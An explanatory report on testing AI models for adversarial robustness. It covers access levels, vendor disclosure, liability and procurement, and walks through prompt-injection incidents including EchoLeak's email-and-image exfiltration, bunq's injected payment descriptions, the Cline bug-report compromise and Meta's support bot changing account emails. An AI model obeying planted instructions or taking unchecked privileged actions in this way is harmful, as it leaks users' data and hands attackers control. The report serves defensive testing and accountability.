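# How buyers can test the adversarial robustness of AI models without the vendor's security assessments

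## What does the buyer of an AI model receive, and what does the vendor keep?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI model, or of a product built on one, to keep behaving acceptably when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The relevant systems include language models, which produce text in reply to text; agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act, for instance by sending mail or querying a database; and classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, for instance payments into fraudulent and legitimate.

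Vendors usually attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, but buyers typically see only a summary of that work or nothing at all. Buyers can still run their own attacks, though how much they can learn from them depends on what they receive from the vendor.

### Three forms of purchase

Many organisations rent a model that stays on the vendor's servers, and their software sends it requests and receives answers through an interface. The buyer writes the instructions that accompany each request, chooses which documents and tools to connect, and can log all requests and answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, consider this the most common position for investigating an AI incident. In their worked example, a financial advice firm deploys a bought assistant with a document store, customer histories and a tool for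 executing transactions, and the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare logs, instructions, stored documents and tool calls, and can replay the incident against the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model to see whether somebody poisoned the training data.

Buyers see less when the model comes inside a finished product. The seller has picked the model, written its instructions and set its filters, and the buyer gets an interface, some settings and whatever logs the seller chooses to export. The seller may be renting the model from another company and may know little more about that company's tests than the buyer does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore hold in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a seller that rents its model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

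A buyer receives the most when it can download the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. With the weights on its own machines, the buyer can inspect the model's internal computations and train it further. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how competition has made many companies more guarded about their data and designs. The makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, however, publish part of this material so that users can evaluate the models themselves. The downloaded files seldom include the training data or the vendor's test records, and the buyer may have to add the protections itself. Meta, for example, publishes its LlamaFirewall filters separately from its open models. According to VentureBeat, these filters cut the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on a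 public benchmark for agents.

### The model and the system around it

Users rarely interact with a model on its own. The surrounding software adds standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters that screen inputs and outputs, documents retrieved to help answer, and tools. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the trained component, from the system, which also includes services, infrastructure and other software. These layers can interact in ways that cause failures even when the model alone would have passed its test. In September 2026 OpenAI described its protections in similar layers: training the model to refuse, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of misuse.

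To interpret a test result, the tester needs to know which of these layers produced it. When a product declines a harmful request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. In the second case, an attack that gets past the filter may reach a model that complies. A buyer that reads only final outputs cannot study the model and the filter separately. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists this limitation among the main weaknesses of testing from outside.

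### The main attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A spammer, for instance, might change a few characters in a message so that a spam filter classifies it as ordinary mail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A customer might get a shop's chatbot to fulfil a forbidden request by presenting it as part of a story.

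In prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against the user's interest. For example, an assistant summarising an inbox might find an instruction in one message to forward the others to a stranger, and follow it.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input. A model that ranks job applications could rank them correctly in every trial and still put any application containing a certain odd phrase at the top. Data extraction means getting a model to disclose information it should not reveal. A support assistant might give out another customer's address from the records it can search, or a model might reproduce personal details from its training data.

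Vendors don't all use these terms the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public description of the model and its safety tests, uses "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions. Only "indirect" prompt injection refers to the planted-instruction attack described above. Anyone comparing two vendors' figures has to check which kind of attack each vendor measured.

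### What each level of access lets a tester find

A buyer can plant instructions in its own documents to test whether the model follows them, without the vendor's help. Finding a backdoor by trial and error is harder because the trigger could be any phrase. Casper and colleagues classify access by what the tester can see, and the table uses their categories.

| Access | What the tester sees | What this adds | Who usually has it |
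|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the tester's choice | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error, attacks developed on another model | Buyers of products and of interface access |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word | Searches guided by how close an attempt came | Buyers whose interface returns such values |
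| White-box | Weights, internal computations, the effect of further training | Attacks computed from the model itself, inspection of what it represents internally, recovery of suppressed abilities | Buyers of downloaded weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Tests aimed at gaps in the vendor's own, tracing of faults to their source | Few buyers |

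White-box attacks are strong because the tester can calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to each part of the input would change the output. The tester makes the most promising change, recalculates and repeats. A black-box tester has to guess at a change and then check the output to see whether it helped. On language models the calculation needs approximations, because text can only change in whole words, but it still produces gibberish attack strings that no human tester would think to type. A buyer without the weights can get some of this benefit by developing an attack on an open model and then trying it on the bought one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both long since superseded, were developed this way.

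With the weights, a tester can also alter the model's internal values directly, which helps find faults such as backdoors that a search through inputs would probably miss. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise say in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that a black-box tester cannot use gradients to detect backdoors. Further training on a few harmful examples can restore abilities that the vendor had trained the model to suppress. Access to outside-the-box material, such as documents on the vendor's tests, is separate from access to the model, and a buyer may have either without the other.

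Casper and colleagues base much of their case on the fact that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot guarantee that none does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing shows how the system behaves in practice, works whatever the model's design, and carries fewer risks for the vendor. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the paper calls black-box access the minimum necessary but not sufficient. Together, the papers imply that a successful attack through the interface gives a buyer solid evidence about the system it bought, including its filters, while a failed search for attacks is much weaker evidence of safety.

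*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) refines the scheme by separating access to the model, information about it and time. It assigns the lowest level of model access to testers who can use only the commercially available model, because production safeguards may hide what the model can do and limits on the number of requests may leave too few trials for a sound statistic. Nearly every buyer of interface access is at this level. The buyer's one advantage is time, since it can go on testing for as long as it uses the model. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. However, Brundage and colleagues warn that vendors' updates can invalidate a buyer's earlier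 results.

Researchers use the access labels inconsistently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the financial firm "grey-box" because it holds logs and tool records, although it sees nothing inside the model. Casper and colleagues count the ability to train a model further as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues count training on the tester's own data as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box. A buyer can describe its position to an auditor or a regulator more clearly by listing what it holds than by claiming one of these levels.

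### What a vendor security assessment contains

A vendor security assessment is the vendor's own record of how it attacked its model, what it found and what it fixed. Going by the inventory by Charnock and colleagues, a full set would include reports with methods, thresholds and results, transcripts of testers' attacks on the model, analyses of how well the safeguards worked, and known vulnerabilities. It would also include the settings at which filters intervene and the attack prompts used in safety training. Brundage and colleagues add scoring rules, logs of the model's outputs and users' reports of weaknesses. The successful attacks would be most useful to a buyer, along with a note of whether each fix held.

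A public system card summarizes the results of the vendor's security tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks, results against attackers that adapt over several turns, and a rate of resistance to indirect prompt injection, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also stated that it ran the jailbreak tests without the model's production safeguards, so they measured only one layer of defense. A buyer can learn from these rates how often attacks failed, but not which attacks succeeded. System cards also disclose some weaknesses. For example, Anthropic noted "a few minor regressions" in Claude Sonnet 5, including greater susceptibility to harmful system prompts.

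Vendors vary widely in what they publish. VentureBeat compared the cards current in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for four settings, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Buyers can also easily pick the wrong number from Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, but the lower figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products. Buyers who reach the model through the interface don't get those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues complain more broadly that public material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets readers see whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

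An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report covers how a company protects its information and systems, such as who may log in and how staff handle incidents. A vendor can hold both even if nobody has ever tried to jailbreak its model.

### Why vendors withhold the rest

Vendors have some good reasons for withholding information. Attack prompts that still work and the exact thresholds of filters would help an attacker as much as a buyer. A vendor with thousands of customers has to assume that a document sent to all of them will leak. Test transcripts may contain hazardous details, for example about pathogens. Rivals could copy methods of selecting data and training for safety, and Charnock and colleagues note that even word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. Supervising access also takes staff time.

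Liability also gives vendors a reason to keep their security assessments private. A record showing that the vendor knew of a weakness and sold the model anyway could help a claimant in court, and Casper and colleagues point out that liability rules may require the disclosure of evidence. Brundage and colleagues discuss protections that would reduce penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct violations, which make sense only if disclosure is risky now.

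These reasons justify less secrecy than vendors practise. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but judge that legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining all the gaps in public reporting. Security is a strong reason to withhold an attack that still works, but a weak reason to withhold the number of attacks found, the settings tested or the date of the last test. In other industries, outsiders read sensitive files under non-disclosure agreements or in supervised reading rooms. A buyer's contract and the law determine whether it can insist on similar access.

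### What only the buyer can test

Even the complete file would describe how the model behaves in the vendor's setup. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced, shows how much an attack's success depends on the setup. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. Later models do far better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, but Anthropic obtained that result in its own software.

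Owotogbe and colleagues state that evidence of robustness under one set of conditions does not establish it under others. A vendor cannot know who can write to the buyer's document store and could therefore plant an instruction there. Nor can it know whether the buyer's agent may only read invoices or also pay them, which largely determines how much harm a successful injection can do. A tool for forty employees also attracts different attacks than a chatbot open to the public. Owotogbe and colleagues presented 128 practitioners with 43 requirements for robustness audits, drawn from the research literature. The one requirement the practitioners added concerned external components and suppliers.

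The financial firm's case shows what the vendor holds and what the buyer holds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give five plausible causes for the assistant's behaviour: poisoned training data, a change to the model, a corrupted entry in the document store, a path for prompt injection, and weak authorisation of the transaction tool. The vendor's files could confirm or rule out the first two. The document store and the tool's permissions belong to the firm. An injected prompt would reach the vendor-trained model through material the firm connected to it, so the firm has to test the model and that material together.

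## What happens when weaknesses remain in a system already in use?

Once a buyer connects a model to its mail, files or payment tools, any weakness in the combined system becomes part of daily operations. Since 2025, researchers and attackers have exposed such weaknesses in assistants at Microsoft, a European bank, the maker of a coding tool and Meta. In each case, the attacker needed a way to get text to the model and a permission that let the model's response do damage.

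### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the company's material, including the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. It gives a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2025) whatever looks relevant. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

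*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of how an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data. The email's instructions were worded as if for its human reader, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts let it through. The email was long and touched on many everyday office topics, which made Copilot likely to retrieve part of it whatever the employee asked. The model then read the email alongside the employee's confidential material and followed the instructions to put the most sensitive item it could find into the web address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser would send that item out without a click.

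Microsoft had two more protections against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the browser page loaded images only from approved domains. The researchers got past the link filter by using a notation it did not detect, and past the image restriction by routing the request through a Teams service on an approved domain.

Copilot could read everything the employee could read, and it processed a stranger's email together with internal files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) treat this mixing as a violation of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. They argue that strictly separating external from internal material could have blocked the attack.

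Only Microsoft could repair the flaw. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. For about four months, Microsoft knew of an unfixed weakness without its customers knowing. Customers could have done little about it, since Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Customers have to take much of that on trust, because an employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the injected text could also make Copilot omit the email from the sources it cited.

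### A bank transfer and a search box

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a similar weakness at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 and write instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it retrieved the description with the other transaction data and displayed a false request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could cite the customer's real transactions.

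The assistant could read the account and show messages in the bank's name, which was enough for a convincing fraud. It did not need the power to move money. Vissers and Van hamme ran the attack only as a controlled demonstration. Their company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in their conclusion that filters are not enough. Still, the test supports that conclusion, because bunq's filter caught a crude injection with high confidence, but a careful one looked like ordinary payment data.

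The remedies Blue41 discussed with bunq included withholding description fields that the assistant does not need, restricting links and watching for unusual outputs. All of these apply to the software around the model, so the bank could fix the problem without waiting for the model's maker, which Blue41 does not name. Blue41 and bunq then checked together that the changes worked, and Blue41 published the case in April 2026.

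Another security company, Rein Security, examined an unnamed retailer's shopping assistant, which used a large cloud provider's AI search service. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the researchers found in March 2026 that the main chat screened out requests unrelated to shopping, but the app's search field screened less and could be used to get around the filter. They say an attacker could then make the assistant fetch hostile web content and carry out actions on the retailer's systems. Outsiders can hardly check the claim while the retailer is unnamed. If it is right, a retailer that had tested only the chat window would have missed the weakness.

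### An attack through a bug report

Cline is a popular AI coding tool whose developers used Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports users file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title went straight into the model's prompt. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), by the security researcher who found the flaw, dates the exposure from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026.

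According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the bot had permission to run commands and to write and edit files. It had no authority to publish software, but it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, with the jobs that released Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who tampered with the cache could take over those jobs and steal their publishing credentials, which also worked for full releases. Cline's developers had therefore given the bot a route to every user of their product, probably without intending to.

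The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that Cline's developers ignored Khan's warnings, the last of them on 7 February. Khan published his findings two days later, and the developers merged a fix about 30 minutes after that, too late to prevent an attack. Rizwan (2026) reports in Cline's *Post-mortem* that on 17 February an unauthorised party used a compromised publishing token to release a new version of the tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer.

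Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to an unknown actor who exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. The version stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the downloads at roughly 4,000. Cline had deleted the vulnerable workflow before the release, but a stolen token still worked. A buyer that closes an entry point also has to revoke any credentials an attacker may have stolen through it.

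### Meta's support assistant and its identity check

In late May 2026, criminals took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes how an attacker used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, started a password reset and asked the assistant to change the email address on file. The assistant sent a confirmation code to the new address, followed by a link for setting a new password. Meta had built the assistant itself, but an organisation that bought a support agent and gave it the same powers would run the same risk.

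Many reports call this prompt injection, although the attackers typed their requests directly into the chat. The more basic fault was that the assistant could change an account's email address without independent proof of who was asking. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions without matching access controls (Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). A better-trained model might have refused more of the requests, but requiring confirmation through the old address would have stopped the takeovers even when the model complied.

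The same attack also defeated a classifier, Meta's automated identity check. In some cases the check required a selfie video, so the attackers made one by running the victim's public photographs through an AI video generator, and the check accepted the clips as genuine. The Decoder cites a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, for this detail and gives no figure for how often the method worked.

The victims included the Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora. Meta later put the total at over 20,000 accounts, according to *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Some short usernames went on sale within minutes, and two of them were reportedly worth more than $1 million together. Meta disabled the vulnerable functions on the evening of 29 May, the day the wave of prominent takeovers began. But the weakness had existed for several months,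 according to chat messages seen by the news site 404 Media and cited in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026).

### What the public record mostly holds

Most published cases are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated, including those at Microsoft, bunq and the retailer, and three more from 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo hid instructions in a calendar invitation and got Google's Gemini to copy a user's private meetings into a new event that the attacker could often read. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* reports that Check Point Research found a way to leak ChatGPT conversations unnoticed, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February. A researcher at Adversa extracted user data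 from Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company.

This record is a poor guide to how often criminals succeed. Security companies publish their discoveries because publicity brings customers, but a company that has lost data has good reason to keep quiet and may not even have noticed the loss. The Cline and Meta incidents became public partly because their effects were impossible to hide. Criminal interest is also growing. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents.

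Official figures may improve because, since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours (Legal 500, *EU Legislation Roundup*, 2026). The reports go to the authorities through a central platform, but buyers may not see them.

Repair times varied widely. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. The makers of Grok learned of their flaw in June 2026, but the assistant was still leaking data when SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) covered it in August. Cline fixed its flaw in half an hour and Meta in one evening, but Cline acted only after Khan had gone public, and Meta only when an attack was under way. These cases are few, but they suggest that a buyer should not expect a private report to produce a quick repair.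 Until the vendor acts, the buyer has to limit the damage through the parts of the system it controls.

### The kinds of harm

Data leaked in the EchoLeak and Gemini demonstrations because the assistant could read private material and also had a way to send it out. Microsoft had not given Copilot the ability to send email, but EchoLeak got data out through an image address. The Gemini demonstration used the assistant's ordinary ability to create a calendar entry. A buyer that lists only the tools labelled "send" or "export" will underestimate what its assistant can disclose.

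The damage at Cline and Meta came from unauthorised actions. The extent of these actions depended on what the bot could access, and the harm they caused also depended on how easily the victim could undo them. One former Meta employee told Reuters that she recovered her account in 5 to 10 minutes. Other owners faced a manual review that, according to The CyberSec Guru, takes days, long enough for a thief to resell the username.

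A wrong decision can cause loss even when the AI system itself doesn't disclose or change anything. Meta's identity check only had to return a false "yes" for other software to act on it. A malware filter fails in the same way when it passes a malicious file. At bunq, a message in the bank's app would have misled the customer into making the wrong decision. Such errors are hard to find afterwards because a log records a false acceptance in the same form as a correct one.

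A flaw in a shared product can also expose all its customers at once. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and EchoLeak did not depend on any one customer's mistake. However, because the product was shared, Microsoft's fix reached every customer without any work on their part. The weaknesses at bunq and Cline came from how each company had set up its own data and permissions, so fixing them does not protect others who have set up another copy of the model in the same way.

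### Liability to the customer

When a company's AI system harms a customer, the customer will usually turn to that company first. An early ruling on such a claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt relied on this and bought full-price tickets, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded applications after travel.

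Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and it had not done so. It also could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, C$812.02 in total.

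Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer without anyone having attacked it. The tribunal's reasoning would fit a case like bunq's fairly well, because there too a customer would rely on a message from the company's own assistant. It fits badly where the customer manipulated the chatbot, since the tribunal required the customer's reliance to be reasonable. Air Canada invoked its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have helped. The tribunal also did not have to consider who had supplied the chatbot. A company that has paid its customer must settle separately whether it can recover the money from its vendor.

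### Recovering the loss from the vendor

Between two businesses, who pays for a loss depends mainly on the contract, and software contracts commonly cap what the supplier has to pay. If the cap equals one year's fees, a buyer that pays €60,000 a year and loses €2 million from a leak can recover at most €60,000, unless an exception in the contract or the applicable law lifts the cap. Some terms leave the whole loss with the customer. For example, JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

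Even without a cap, the buyer has to show that the vendor was at fault or broke the contract. EchoLeak would have been a comparatively clear case, since the defect lay in Microsoft's service and customers had no setting that could stop it. Cline would have had a weak claim against Anthropic, because Cline had let strangers write to a bot that could run commands. Many disputes will fall in between, where the model followed planted instructions and the buyer gave it too much access. Dated test results and logs can help establish which side's part of the system failed, but they can also hurt the buyer if they show that it knew of the weakness and kept using the system.

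### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says this includes software supplied as a cloud service. The directive originally applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to "after 8 December", so products from 9 December onwards are covered. The 1985 directive still applies to older products.

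Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. They can also claim for losses that result from such damage, but not for purely financial losses. Much of the harm from attacks on AI systems therefore falls outside the directive.

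| Loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A company's confidential documents leak through its assistant | No, since a company is not a natural person |
| A person's private data leak | Not for the leak alone; data protection law still applies |
| A bank customer loses money to a false message in the bank's app | No, if money is the only loss |
| A hijacked agent wipes a developer's work files | No, since the data serve professional purposes |
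| A hijacked agent wipes a person's family photographs | Yes, if a defect in the software caused the loss |

Where the directive does apply, a court may not reduce the manufacturer's liability because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage, but it may do so if the injured person was at fault. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they judge whether a product is defective. A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with existing scientific and technical knowledge. That argument would be hard to sustain for prompt injection in general, but a vendor might try it for a new attack technique.

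Under the directive, a buyer can itself be liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name or trademark on a product, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A company that sells a purchased agent under its own brand may therefore be liable to injured customers for a model whose internals it has never seen. No contract can limit that liability to the injured person. The company may seek reimbursement from the model's vendor under national law, but a contract between the two businesses may still cap the amount, because the ban on caps protects only the injured person.

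A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This would often include a vendor's security assessment and, if the buyer is being sued, the buyer's test records. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant may rebut that presumption. The court can protect trade secrets.

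How much national law adds to this varies by country. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* found in October 2026 that Germany had made substantial progress in implementing the directive, while Spain was at an early stage. Italy has gone further for AI. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that, under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system can obtain evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly.

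A separate EU directive on AI liability might have closed some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew its proposal. Brando Benifei, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, argues for a new attempt in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late October that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving such rules. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed extending strict product liability to software and AI systems. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report late that year.

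## What may a buyer test, and what can it require the vendor to disclose?

A buyer is free to attack the parts of a system that it built itself, such as its document store and the permissions of its tools. Its contract with the vendor may forbid attempts to defeat the model or the vendor's filters. The contract also determines what the vendor must disclose about its own tests, apart from a few disclosures required by law.

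### Testing under ordinary terms of service

Anyone who rents a model accepts the vendor's terms of service and usually an acceptable use policy. These commonly prohibit users from bypassing safeguards, reverse-engineering the service or generating harmful material. The prohibitions are aimed at misuse, but a jailbreak test involves the same actions. Some policies exempt testing that the vendor has authorised, so a buyer should look for that exemption and get the authorisation in writing.

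The buyer's risk depends on the test. Hiding a harmless instruction in its own sample invoice, to see whether its assistant obeys, differs little from ordinary use. Hundreds of automated requests for dangerous material resemble an attack and may trigger the vendor's misuse detection. Probing the vendor's servers or trying to reach other customers' data goes beyond testing what the buyer purchased and may break computer-misuse law. Buyers should also check for limits on automated requests and for confidentiality clauses that restrict publishing the results.

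The most immediate danger is that the vendor suspends the account. If the buyer's live product runs on the same account, a security test can take the product offline. The vendor could also claim breach of contract. Using a separate test account and telling the vendor the dates and purpose of the test beforehand make a misunderstanding less likely, but they do not replace permission.

Independent researchers have the same problem. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies protect good-faith safety research from legal action and account suspension. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up led by Longpre, also proposed standard reports for flaws, broader disclosure programmes and a way to pass reports to everyone a flaw affects.

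These proposals were written for research in the public interest. A company testing a product for its own use would benefit only if the vendor worded its promise broadly enough to cover that testing. A buyer would also need to check what a vendor's bug bounty programme covers. These programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but they grew out of conventional software security and may exclude jailbreaks. Neither arrangement requires a vendor to share its own test results with a buyer.

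### Testing rights in US federal purchasing

A large customer can write testing rights into its purchase contract, and the US federal government has the most developed rules for doing so. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (memorandum M-25-22) in April 2025. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

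OMB says agencies must test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before awarding a contract. It also wants demonstrations in conditions close to actual use, including the characteristics of the agency's own network, and tells agencies to consider building a test environment on government systems. This is good advice for a buyer worried about prompt injection, because an attack can succeed in one setup and fail in another.

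The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly after the award, for example every quarter. Agencies must use test data they have defined themselves, as similar as possible to the data in actual use, and the vendor should not have access to it. If an agency tests an assistant with fifty emails containing planted instructions, a vendor that obtained those emails could adjust a filter to catch all fifty while still missing similar ones. Passing the next test would then be weak evidence that the assistant resists such attacks.

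This rule is hard to follow when the model runs on the vendor's servers, since every test input passes through them. The agency then has to host the system itself or rely on a contract that bars the vendor from keeping or using the test inputs.

Vendors must also provide the access and time an independent evaluation needs. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but it must monitor the work closely and require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable. For an attack test, the vendor would have to supply details that public system cards rarely give in full: the attack inputs, the model version, the safeguards in force, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.

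The contract must describe the vendor's own testing and validation procedures and must not prevent the agency from sharing those procedures or the results internally. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor return to the previous version if the new one fails.

None of these provisions specifically requires an agency to attack the system. OMB's memo refers to capabilities, limitations, performance and risks, terms broad enough to include jailbreaks and prompt injection. It mentions red teaming only in a footnote about developing general test methods, an activity outside the memo's scope. An agency could therefore comply by measuring how accurately an assistant answers ordinary questions, without attacking it.

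Another OMB memo, from December 2025, sets out the minimum that agencies must request from vendors of language models. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), this includes an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to give feedback, and model, system or data cards. The cards should summarise the training process, identified risks and their mitigations, and benchmark scores. A vendor could meet these requests largely with documents it already publishes, and would not have to disclose any successful attacks.

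The memo carries out a July 2025 executive order, which also directs agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights. Federal buyers of rented models will therefore seldom be able to run attacks that need the weights.

### GSA's clause on language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many contracts for the rest of the government, has turned some of these aims into contract language in clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies if the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. This scope is considerably narrower than that of GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which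 covered contracts for AI capabilities in general.

The final clause gives the government the right to run "automated assessments" of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government" (quoted in Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The list does not name adversarial attacks, but automated jailbreak tests would fit under "safety", and the government could add prompt injection or data extraction as another factor.

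The word "automated" could restrict testing more than the list of subjects does. Skilled testers often find weaknesses by hand, adjusting each attempt to the model's last answer, and a contractor could argue that the clause does not cover manual testing. In addition, the right concerns the model, whereas many successful attacks depend on the documents and tools connected to it. An agency that wants to test the complete system should name manual testing and the connected documents and tools in its contract.

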